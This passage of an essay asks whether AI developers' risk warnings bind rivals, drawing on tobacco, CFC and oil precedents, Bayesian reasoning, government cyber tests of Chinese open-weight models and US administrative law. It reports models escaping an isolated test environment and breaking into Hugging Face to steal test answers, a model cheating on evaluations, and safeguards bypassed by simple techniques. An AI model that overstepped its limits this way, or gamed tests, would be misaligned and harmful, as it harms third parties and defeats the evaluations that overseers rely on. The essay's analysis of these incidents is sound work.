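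The attorneys general settled with Liggett mainly to get evidence against its rivals. Liggett's payments were modest, at a quarter of its pretax profits for 25 years, or about $2 million a year at its recent profit level. But Liggett also agreed to provide witnesses and internal documents and to give up its right to keep its lawyers' papers confidential. Some of those papers recorded joint discussions with its rivals' lawyers. The same day, Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard obtained an order from a judge in North Carolina barring Liggett from handing over documents they considered confidential. Under the settlement, Liggett would deposit the disputed papers with the courts hearing the lawsuits, and each judge would decide what the states could see.

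The holdouts' actions that day suggest they were more worried about the documents than about Liggett's statement. They could answer its opinion of cigarettes with a press release, but they needed a judge to keep records of their own conduct out of court.

The other companies settled later, and for much more. Lorillard's parent company, Loews, reported that Lorillard and others agreed in January 1998 to pay Texas $725 million up front. That November, the largest companies reached a settlement with 46 states that was worth about $206 billion over 25 years and restricted their advertising. The companies gave their own consent, under pressure from lawsuits that could have cost them more. In January 2003, almost six years after Liggett, Philip Morris first conceded in a court filing that nicotine in cigarette smoke is addictive.

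In 2006, a court bound the major tobacco companies without their consent. Judge Gladys Kessler found that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public. Her *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* required them to publish corrective statements about the health effects of smoking, its addictiveness and their manipulation of nicotine. After years of appeals, the statements ran as advertisements in 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

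The U.S. Department of Justice had argued that Liggett could not show it had left the conspiracy, but Kessler found that it had withdrawn in 1997 and had since helped investigators, as Oncology News International's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks* reported. She exempted it from her order. Oddly, the conspiracy rule meant that statements made to conceal the dangers could count against fellow conspirators, but it is hard to see how Liggett's honest statement in 1997 could have qualified, since it did nothing to advance the concealment.

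Liggett's concession was probably among the least important of the things that eventually bound the holdouts. Medical research had established the harm decades earlier. The states had already sued, and Sarokin had found evidence of a conspiracy nine years before Liggett settled. The concession helped politically, and tobacco shares fell on the news, but investors were also reacting to the documents and the prospect of more lawsuits.

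The comparison with AI fails mainly because researchers had already measured the harm from cigarettes by comparing death rates among smokers and nonsmokers. The case that smoking kills would have been just as strong without Liggett's statement. No one can make such a comparison for a catastrophe that has not happened. Researchers can study smaller incidents, such as agents breaking into other companies' systems, but they have to extrapolate from those to mass death or a permanent loss of control. Developers' warnings therefore matter more as evidence in the AI debate than Liggett's acknowledgment did in the tobacco debate, which also makes the developers' motives more troubling.

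AI developers that concede risks also have less evidence to disclose about their rivals than Liggett did. Liggett held records of what its rivals had said in private meetings. Anthropic can publish its own test results and incident reports, but it presumably has none of Meta's files.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. The danger was still partly a forecast, and DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the theory. But the company promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they caused a health hazard through ozone loss.

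In 1985 British scientists reported the ozone hole, a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1986 an American alliance of CFC producers and users said it could accept a limit on the growth of global capacity, and within days DuPont endorsed international limits. DuPont accepted that unlimited growth was unwise but did not yet concede that CFCs had damaged the ozone layer.

The Montreal Protocol followed on September 16, 1987. Governments agreed to freeze consumption of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. DuPont supported the treaty but opposed going further. Early in 1988, three U.S. senators reminded the company of its old promise. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, answered on March 4 that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later, an international panel organized by NASA reported that ozone had already thinned over the populated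 middle latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere. On March 24, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs altogether.

The senators' letter is a good example of a concession used as consent. They could hold DuPont to its promise because DuPont had made it, but they had no basis for sending such a letter to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain or Atochem in France. Even DuPont at first refused to accept that the condition had been met, though it changed its position within three weeks because of new measurements.

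European producers had resisted deep cuts for years, arguing that the science was uncertain and substitutes were not ready. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled that many Europeans suspected the Americans of using an environmental scare to help their own chemical companies. They had some reason to, because DuPont had restarted its research on substitutes, which would cost more than CFCs and sell poorly as long as CFCs remained legal. DuPont could afford to lose CFCs, which brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, and a rule that bound everyone would create a market for the substitutes.

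The treaty and the national laws that carried it out bound holdouts such as ICI, whether or not they agreed with DuPont. Countries that joined had to restrict trade in CFCs with those that did not, so staying out was costly. In 1990 governments agreed to end production of the main CFCs in developed countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996.

DuPont's shift mattered more than Liggett's. When the largest producer says that substitutes are feasible, others find it harder to call a ban impossible, and DuPont's support in 1986 gave American negotiators more room. But governments signed the treaty six months before DuPont accepted a full phaseout, so that announcement could only have helped with the later, stricter limits. DuPont also seems to have responded to the measurements and the prospect of regulation at least as much as it influenced others.

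The comparison with CFCs fails partly because AI models differ in their training and abilities. A molecule of a given CFC does the same damage whoever makes it, so evidence against DuPont's product was also evidence against ICI's. Scientists could also measure ozone loss directly, and refrigerators still worked with a new coolant. No AI developer has a substitute that does everything a frontier model does and that everyone accepts as safe. A developer that had one would probably warn about other companies' models more often, and its rivals would have good reason to question its motives.

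### BP and Exxon

On May 19, 1997, two months after Liggett's settlement, BP's chief executive, John Browne, gave a speech on climate change at Stanford University. He accepted that there was an effective consensus among leading scientists that people were influencing the climate, though he thought much remained uncertain. He said the time to consider policy was before the link with greenhouse gases was conclusively proven, once "the possibility cannot be discounted" and society took it seriously, and that BP had reached that point.

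This is closer to what AI developers concede than anything Liggett or DuPont said. Browne did not claim that the worst would happen, and he rejected the view that companies could wait for proof of harm. But he asked for precaution without asking that oil companies bear the burden of proof, and BP continued to look for oil.

BP had already left the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that opposed mandatory cuts in emissions. Leaving a trade association is the clearest way for a company to show that the group no longer represents it. Exxon stayed, and its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil congress in Beijing that October that the case for global warming was far from airtight and that waiting 20 years to act would make little difference to temperatures in the middle of the next century. Exxon's own scientists had been projecting substantial warming from fossil fuels since the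 late 1970s. Those projections would be far more useful against Exxon in court than Browne's speech, because they were statements by its own employees.

Exxon faced few binding limits. Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997, but the United States never ratified it. The European Union's carbon market has covered Exxon's refineries there since 2005, but no American statute has capped the emissions from the oil and gas Exxon sells. BP's example may have made it easier for Shell to leave the coalition in 1998, but it did not lead to a law.

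The difference from the ozone case is probably commercial. DuPont could hope to sell the replacement for CFCs, while BP and Exxon both earned most of their money from oil, the product that would have to be replaced. BP had some reason to favor climate policy because it also sold natural gas, which emits less carbon dioxide than coal, but it had no substitute for oil ready to sell at the same scale.

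In 1998 BP set a target of cutting its own emissions to 10 percent below their 1990 level by 2010, and it said it met the target about eight years early. The target did not cover the much larger emissions from customers who burned its fuel. In February 2025 BP announced that it would spend more on oil and gas and cut more than $5 billion a year from its planned investment in cleaner energy. Browne's speech could not prevent this, because later managers are free to abandon a voluntary position.

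Browne could also cite evidence in 1997 that did not depend on BP, because scientists had recorded rising carbon dioxide since 1958 and had long temperature records to compare with it. The danger he described would grow over decades, leaving time to learn from early damage, whereas Amodei fears that self-improving AI could leave much less time. That possibility strengthens the case for acting before there is proof, but it gives Exxon's counterparts in AI no more reason to feel bound by a competitor's concession.

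## Whether a warning about one company's models is evidence about another's

Exxon did not have to agree with Browne, but its shareholders could still have learned from his speech. Exxon's oil warms the planet just as BP's does, so if Browne was right about BP's product, he was right about Exxon's too. An AI developer's warning may be informative about its rivals' models in the same way, whether or not those rivals agree with it. How informative it is depends on how closely the companies' models resemble each other and on how much a warning should count when other developers disagree with it.

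### Combining warnings and denials

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine conflicting statements. It works most simply with odds, so a 20 percent chance becomes odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Each statement gets a likelihood ratio, *L*. This is the chance that the speaker would make the statement if the danger were real, divided by the chance that the same speaker would make it if there were no danger. Multiplying the starting ("prior") odds by all the ratios gives the new ("posterior") odds:

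posterior odds = prior odds × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × … × *L*ₙ

A ratio of 2 doubles the odds, a ratio of 1 leaves them alone, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that frontier models could cause a catastrophe within ten years, which is odds of 0.25. Three developers then say the models could, and two say they couldn't. If each warning has a likelihood ratio of 2 and each denial has one of 0.7, the new odds are 0.25 × 2³ × 0.7² = 0.98, a probability of about 49 percent. Without the denials, it would be 67 percent.

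The example gives a denial less weight than a warning, on the assumption that a company selling AI would often deny a danger whether or not it existed. A reader who trusts both camps equally can use 0.5 for each denial, which lowers the result to 33 percent.

The calculation also assumes that all five speakers are answering the same question, which real developers rarely do. Jensen Huang's denial was only about 2030, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 for anything that might happen in 2035, and neither Arthur Mensch nor Mark Zuckerberg rules the danger out. Flat denials are rarer among the dissenters than the example suggests. Silence also has a likelihood ratio close to 1 if the company would have kept quiet whether or not the danger was real.

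### Speakers who share their sources

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the speakers reached their views independently, and AI developers did not. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis read the same research and hire from the same small pool. Their companies train models by similar methods on much of the same data, and all three benefit if the public thinks their products are extraordinarily powerful. If one of them is wrong about the danger, the other two are probably wrong for the same reason.

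Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview several people from one neighborhood, whose answers tend to resemble one another. They discount the number of interviews, and the same discount can serve as a rough correction here. If *r* measures how strongly the speakers' errors go together, from 0 for independent speakers to 1 for speakers who simply echo one another, then *n* statements are worth about

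*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With *r* at 0.5, the three warnings in the example are worth 1.5 and the two denials 1.33. The new odds are then 0.25 × 2^1.5 × 0.7^1.33, or about 0.44, and the probability is about 31 percent. The five statements together have moved the estimate by 11 points, when they seemed to move it by 29.

The formula is exact for the average of equally correlated measurements, but using its result as an exponent on likelihood ratios is an approximation. A proper calculation would need the probabilities of hearing these five statements if the danger were real and if it were not, and nobody knows them. The approximation also treats the two camps as independent, though Zuckerberg and Amodei presumably read many of the same papers.

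Even so, the formula shows that the number of signatures is a poor measure of evidence. If *r* is the correlation between speakers' errors, any number of speakers provide at most as much evidence as 1/*r* independent ones, which is two when *r* is 0.5. If the errors of everyone who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were that strongly correlated, and each signature alone had a likelihood ratio of 2, all the signatures together could raise a 20 percent estimate to at most 50 percent. A warning from someone with different training, data and employer would add more than another hundred signatures from Anthropic.

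### What the speakers gain

A speaker's incentives change the ratio. Suppose a company would issue a warning with probability 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.3 if it were not, a ratio of 2. If warnings also bring the company publicity, or rules that its competitors would find harder to meet, it might issue the warning with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.7 if it were not. The ratio would then drop to 1.14.

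The same thing happens to denials. A chip seller that would lose business in a slowdown might deny the danger with probability 0.85 if it were real and 0.9 if it were not, a ratio of 0.94. With three warnings and two denials of this kind, the estimate rises only from 20 percent to 25 percent, even if all the speakers are independent.

Huang and Mensch both suspect that the companies issuing warnings have ulterior motives. If they are right, the warnings should barely change an outsider's estimate of the risk. But a motive for warning moves the likelihood ratio toward 1, not below it, so it gives no reason to think that AI is safe. Critics of the warnings often treat such a motive as evidence of safety, and people who dismiss Huang because Nvidia sells chips make the reverse mistake of treating his motive as evidence of danger.

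In August 2026 Zhipu came close to issuing a warning against its own interest. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported the company's warning that its new model, GLM-5.3, was very capable at finding and exploiting security flaws. Zhipu said it would hold back the model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. That delay is a real but small sacrifice in a fast market, and the warning also advertises the model's abilities. Zhipu warned of cyberattacks, not mass death, so it did not concede a catastrophic risk. But Zhipu is outside the circle of American developers and had taken no position on catastrophe, and it was warning about its own model.

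### From one company's models to another's

So far the estimate has been about frontier models in general. Many of the developers' most specific statements are about their own models, and a company like Zhipu can accept them all and still say that its own models are different. If A means "Anthropic's models are dangerous" and B means "the other company's models are dangerous", then

P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A) + P(B | not A) × (1 − P(A))

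where P(B | A) is the chance that the other company's models are dangerous if Anthropic's are.

Suppose, again for illustration, that the warnings raise P(A) from 20 to 31 percent. If the two companies' models are very similar, P(B | A) might be 80 percent and P(B | not A) 5 percent, and P(B) then rises from 20 to 28 percent. If the models have little in common, P(B | A) might be 30 percent and P(B | not A) 17.5 percent, and P(B) then rises from 20 to only 21 percent. A warning can therefore be sincere and well informed and still provide almost no evidence about a rival's models.

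Nobody has to guess how similar the models are, because outsiders can test them. Most of the public tests cover Chinese open-weight models.

### Tests of Kimi K3

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that evaluate advanced models. In July 2026 they tested Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that had alarmed the Trump administration, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

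One test measured how far each model could get toward a working attack using 41 known flaws in part of a web browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, and Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached that stage on about half of the flaws.

The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The institutes estimate that it would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the strongest American models to between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts, and the two most reliable closed models completed it in 6 and 7.

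The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to do so. The institutes had switched off the outer layer of the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the scores compare what the models can do, not the products customers use.

Someone who judged Moonshot's Kimi K3 only by Amodei's warnings about AI and hacking would have been partly right. It had the same kind of hacking ability as the American models, but much less of it.

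### Tests of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers more subjects. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and gave it standard tests in mathematics, science, software and cybersecurity. Overall, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months before it. In cybersecurity, it roughly matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it.

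Zhipu had rated the model more highly, placing its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On one of CAISI's private tests, in which models rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored about 42 percent, Opus 4.8 about 61 percent and GPT-5.5 about 78 percent. Developers can't prepare their models for a private test, so its results are probably more reliable than a company's own. But Zhipu can't easily market its model as nearly equal to Anthropic's and also argue that Anthropic's warnings are irrelevant to it.

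The safety nonprofit SaferAI also evaluated GLM-5.2 and, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, placed it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biological tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks involving cyberattacks or biology that someone could misuse. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it, which leaves that comparison incomplete.

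CAISI's findings on refusals are compatible with the other evaluation if GLM-5.2 responds mainly to how a request sounds. The model refused most questions that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI used well-known tricks for getting around safeguards. But it never refused in ten tasks where it had to build a working attack step by step without an openly malicious request. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 was better than other open-weight models at resisting outsiders' attempts to hijack it, so Zhipu had not neglected security altogether.

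The evidence on biology is thinner. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but it did not check whether the answers were correct. SaferAI's result suggests real ability, but a few months' difference on a set of test questions is far from showing that a model could help someone cause an epidemic.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete attacks on software without human help, as their company's Claude Mythos Preview could. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude. Readers could reasonably discount the comparison of safeguards because Anthropic competes with Zhipu. The finding on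 ability has better support because CAISI had separately examined GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities and ranked it first among open-weight models.

Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier and limited access to it because it was skilled at hacking. Anthropic expected other companies' models to eventually have the same skill. Zhipu had not agreed with that warning or conceded anything at the time. By Anthropic's account, the warning was still correct about Zhipu's next model, and Zhipu said something similar in August. This is the best example so far of one company's warning applying to another company's models.

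### How many months behind

If open-weight models trail the best closed models by a steady interval, a warning about today's best closed model is also a forecast about other companies' models some months from now. Several groups have estimated that lag. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 narrow hacking tasks and on simulated networks. The research group Epoch AI keeps a running list of its estimates in *Open-weight models*, and its latest cyber estimate is in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026). Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on a general index and counts the days since a public closed model first reached that score.

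| Estimate | Open-weight model | Abilities compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
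| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | About 6 months |

The estimates are close enough to rule out these developers being years behind, but they conflict on whether the gap is shrinking. AISI had measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so its newer figure suggested that open models were catching up, but the October estimate of 6 to 7 months falls within the old range. The groups use different tests, which could easily account for a difference of a month or two.

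All of these figures are based on released models. Raschka points out that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Moonshot is therefore probably more than three months behind the best model inside Anthropic or OpenAI, but no outsider knows how far behind.

The lag also varies between abilities, so a single figure for it can mislead. On Raschka's general index, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it came out, but it was much further behind in the institutes' hardest cyber tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, may be the reason. One plausible mechanism is that closed models refuse to write attacks, so a model trained on their answers gets few examples of attacks. If so, distillation makes two models alike only in the subjects where the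 stronger one answers freely. AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results, and the same caution applies to using a general score as a measure of danger.

AISI also doubted that anyone could extrapolate the trend. Its comparison covered closed models released by February 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances AISI had seen. It could not predict whether open models would make similar advances. GLM-5.3 suggests that they can, at least in part.

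### The break-in at Hugging Face

Incidents are stronger evidence than warnings because they don't depend on anyone's opinion being right. The clearest example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI (2026) reports that it was measuring how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could attack software. It told the models to attempt advanced attacks, and it had made them less likely to refuse and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous activity. The models worked in an isolated environment without direct internet access, and they used a great deal of computing power to find a way out. They then worked out that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, broke into its systems and took them. OpenAI called the models "hyperfocused" on solving the test. It had not told them to leave the test environment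 or attack Hugging Face.

Hugging Face said the attack was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", as quoted in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face's staff first tried to defend themselves with a model from a leading American laboratory, but its guardrails hindered them. They switched to an open model from Zhipu.

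Each company drew a lesson that suited its business. OpenAI concluded that safeguards must keep up with capabilities, and invited security teams to apply for special access to its models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that safety "will be solved in the open", with broad access to AI for every defender. The Next Web reported that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks Delangue overstates what defenders can do, because a hospital can't change its methods in a week as a criminal group can. But OpenAI and Hugging Face agree on the main events, and OpenAI had a strong incentive to understate their seriousness.

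The incident is less direct evidence about Zhipu's or Moonshot's models because one of the models involved was a prototype that no other company has, and OpenAI supplied the computing power and the instructions to attack. However, anyone who downloads an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 can permanently remove its safeguards, whereas OpenAI had to weaken its own safeguards to run the test.

Some evidence also suggests that the underlying tendency is not limited to OpenAI's models. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model broke its instructions in separate evaluations. Cheating on a test is far less serious than breaking into another company, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in order to cheat on a test. It would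 be surprising if two companies on different continents had produced the same habit by coincidence. Both presumably reward their models for correct answers during training, which can teach a model to get the answer by whatever means work.

According to Chan and Ortutay, one of Meta's own models had hacked another company by August 10, so judging Meta's models doesn't require an inference from another company's. To know what the incident implies, we would also need to know whether anyone had told the model to attack and which safeguards were running. But because the model was Meta's, the incident should count for more in judging Meta's models than any number of essays by Amodei.

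### Which dangers carry over

A warning about one company's models carries over best to another's when the danger depends on a measured ability. If Anthropic says a certain level of skill lets a model attack weakly defended networks, and CAISI finds that level of skill in a Moonshot model, the warning applies to Moonshot's model too, whatever Moonshot thinks of the risk. But the warning carries over only for the ability that someone has tested. The evidence is good for hacking, weaker for biology, and very limited for the ability to escape human control.

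A warning about one company's models is not evidence about another's when the danger depends on safeguards, because safeguards differ too much between companies. This difference often weakens the dissenter's case. Anthropic's account of the risk from its own released models assumes that Claude will refuse most dangerous requests, and a rival with a slightly weaker model and no effective safeguards could pose a greater risk of misuse. As Papadatos put it, "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." The Next Web reported that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but because these models are closed, the companies can fix weaknesses once they learn of them.

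Warnings about dangers that depend on scale also apply poorly to companies with less computing power. The swarms of agents and self-improving systems that worry Amodei need enormous amounts of it, and Lin Junyang estimates that Chinese companies have far less than American ones. A developer with a small fraction of Anthropic's computing power could have an equally capable model and still be unable to run that kind of research program. A developer's shortage of computing power does less to prevent misuse by outsiders, because misuse needs less of it and the users pay for it. AISI estimated that a single long attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and little more than $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

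Warnings about unreleased models are the hardest to apply to other companies. When Amodei says that progress inside Anthropic has sped up sharply, he may be describing systems that no competitor has and no outsider can examine. His statement could be excellent evidence about Anthropic but almost none about Mistral's current products, though it may become evidence about Mistral if the company builds something similar.

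One developer's concessions are therefore limited evidence about another's models. Once CAISI has measured how well Kimi K3 can hack, a rival chief executive's opinion of the model adds very little. Developers' testimony is most valuable on matters outsiders can't test, such as private models and the pace of internal research, but one company's testimony reveals the least about another on those same matters.

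### The dissenters' best reply

A dissenter can accept every result above and still argue that dangerous behavior in a test does not establish a risk of catastrophe. No one was defending the simulated network, and its designers had deliberately left a path through it. The models were following instructions to attack and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In the real incident, OpenAI's models stole the answers to a test, and Hugging Face's staff noticed and stopped them. Causing mass death would take many further steps that no model has taken.

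Likelihood ratios make the reply more precise. Suppose that a model on course to cause a catastrophe would complete the simulated attack with probability 0.9, and that a model that will never cause one would complete it with probability 0.8, because any very good programmer does well at such tasks. The ratio is then 1.125, so a completed attack raises a 20 percent estimate of catastrophe only to 22 percent. The same result is nearly conclusive evidence that the model can break into a badly protected network. People who cite hacking scores as proof of an extinction risk are mistaking strong evidence of hacking ability for strong evidence of that risk.

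The reply is less convincing about the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had designed its test environment to prevent an escape, but the models got out and attacked a real company in pursuit of a goal that nobody cared about very much. Before July, a skeptic could say that AI models break out of test environments and deceive testers only in scenarios that researchers have written to produce that behavior. OpenAI said the incident implied that abilities once seen only in tests "do apply in real-world settings". Epoch AI also found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for a widely used browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. The browser is a real product with real defenders, though working attacks on it are still a long way from a catastrophe.

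No test of today's models can settle whether more capable systems would go from breaking into companies to doing irreversible harm. On this question, the developers who issue warnings are extrapolating as much as their critics. They have seen more of the recent trend but have no special knowledge of where it ends, so their forecasts deserve less weight than their reports of what their models have already done.

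The reply also applies equally to every company. If tests and break-ins reveal little about catastrophe, that is true for Anthropic's models as well as Zhipu's, so a dissenter who relies on this argument has to say that the danger is unproven for all companies.

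## How general rules bind companies that concede nothing

An unproven danger can still be a good reason for a law, and legislatures often act before the facts are certain. They also don't need the consent of the companies they regulate. If other companies' concessions are just one reason for a general rule, Meta gains little by pointing out that it made none. The question then is how much lawmakers must know before they act, which in American law depends mainly on who makes the rule.

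### Individual charges and general rules

Around 1900, Denver paved a street and charged the cost to the owners of the land along it. The owners could object in writing, but the city council set each owner's share without hearing them. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the Supreme Court held that the owners had a constitutional right to argue their case and, if necessary, to present evidence.

A few years later, Colorado officials raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40 percent, and a landowner complained that it had not had a hearing either. The landowner lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that when a rule applies to more than a few people, it is impractical to give each of them a direct voice, and that taxpayers in general had to rely on their power over the people who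 make the rules. The street-paving case had involved a small number of owners who were "exceptionally affected, in each case upon individual grounds" (quoted in MDWiki, "Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization").

A rule for frontier developers might cover fewer than a dozen companies, but in deciding who is owed an individual hearing, courts have come to pay less attention to the number of people affected than to the kind of decision. In *United States v. Florida East Coast Railway* (1973), the Supreme Court let regulators set charges for the use of freight cars by general rule, without giving each railroad an oral hearing. A requirement that every developer above a certain level of capability prove its models safe would probably count as a general rule too, as long as lawmakers did not base it on one company's conduct. Meta would then have no right to a trial on whether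 Amodei's warnings were correct. It would have a right to be heard if an agency decided that a particular Meta model failed the test, because that is a finding about one company.

Holmes's reasoning also suits Meta better than most taxpayers. Zuckerberg circulated the draft of the White House accord on AI, so he has influence over the people who make the rules.

### How much Congress has to know

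Congress needs very little evidence to regulate business. *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) concerned a law that required cable television operators to obtain local franchises but exempted some systems serving buildings with a common owner or manager. Companies that served separately owned buildings challenged the distinction as irrational. The Supreme Court upheld it and wrote that a legislative choice may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". A challenger must rule out every conceivable reason for such a law, including reasons no legislator mentioned.

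If Congress required all frontier developers to prove their models safe, a company that challenged the law as pointless would bear the burden of persuasion in court and would very likely lose, whether Congress had cited Amodei, someone else or nobody. Courts defer to Congress partly because voters can remove legislators who speculate badly. A law that survives a challenge can still be unwise, so the quality of the evidence matters a great deal to whether Congress should pass it, even though it hardly affects whether courts would uphold it.

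Congress can also decide in advance who loses when the facts are unclear, by writing a presumption into a statute. Breathing coal dust causes pneumoconiosis, or black lung, but it is often hard to establish what made a particular miner ill. Congress therefore told courts and officials to presume that mining had caused the disease if the miner had worked in coal mines for at least ten years. If a miner with that much experience died of a respiratory disease, they were to presume that it was black lung. Unless mine operators could rebut these presumptions, they had to pay, even for some miners who had left the industry before the law passed.

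The operators challenged the law in *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.* (1976) and lost. The U.S. Supreme Court found a "rational connection between the fact proved and the ultimate fact presumed". It also upheld a presumption, which operators could not rebut, that miners with the most serious form of the disease were totally disabled.

Both sides in that case agreed that coal dust causes black lung and that longer exposure makes it more likely. A presumption that any highly capable AI model could cause a catastrophe would rest on less evidence, because nobody has observed such a catastrophe. The Court might still uphold it, because it gives Congress wide latitude in economic matters. But Congress can require developers to prove a model is safe before releasing it, as it does for drugs, without presuming anything about the danger.

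Developers might persuade courts to apply a more demanding test by arguing that a law restricts speech, for example by stopping them from publishing a model's weights. Cable companies made a free-speech argument in the *Turner Broadcasting* cases of the 1990s, when they challenged a federal law requiring them to carry local stations. The Supreme Court asked whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, and it upheld the law by one vote. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects model weights. If they applied the *Turner* test to an AI law, sworn testimony from developers about the danger would become much more useful to the government.

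### What an agency has to show

Agencies write most of the detailed rules, and courts expect more of them. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the limit for benzene, which causes leukemia, from 10 parts per million of workplace air to 1. OSHA had little evidence of harm at levels near 10, but its policy was to assume that no amount of a carcinogen is safe unless someone proves otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage.

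The Supreme Court struck the new limit down in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. In the lead opinion, four justices wrote that OSHA first had to show that the old limit more likely than not left workers facing a significant risk. They suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death would clearly not be significant, while one in a thousand might well be. OSHA did not need scientific certainty, and it could make cautious assumptions if a body of reputable scientific thought supported them.

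This requirement came from the workplace safety statute, not from the Constitution. The four justices noted that Congress had put the burden on industry in some other toxic-substance laws but not in this one. Warnings from some developers therefore don't authorize an agency to adopt affirmative safety on its own. Congress has to give it that power, and in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Supreme Court required clear authorization when an agency claims power over questions of great economic and political significance.

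The Benzene test also works poorly for small chances of enormous harm. Suppose officials believe there is a 40 percent chance that a technology carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and a 60 percent chance that the risk is negligible. Their overall estimate is 4 percent, which is 40 times the one-in-a-thousand level that the justices thought might be significant. But they also think it more likely than not that the risk is insignificant, so on a strict reading of the test they could not act. Under an affirmative safety statute, the same uncertainty would count against the developer.

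An agency that has the necessary power must still give sound reasons for its decisions. In 1981 the federal traffic safety agency withdrew a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Carmakers had planned to install mostly detachable belts, and the agency doubted that these would do much good. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court found the withdrawal arbitrary, partly because the agency had never considered simply requiring airbags. Whether it adopts or removes a rule, an agency must examine the relevant data, consider the important aspects of the problem and give an explanation that fits the evidence. Officials who shared Jensen Huang's view of AI therefore could not cancel a safety rule just by calling the fears behind it unscientific.

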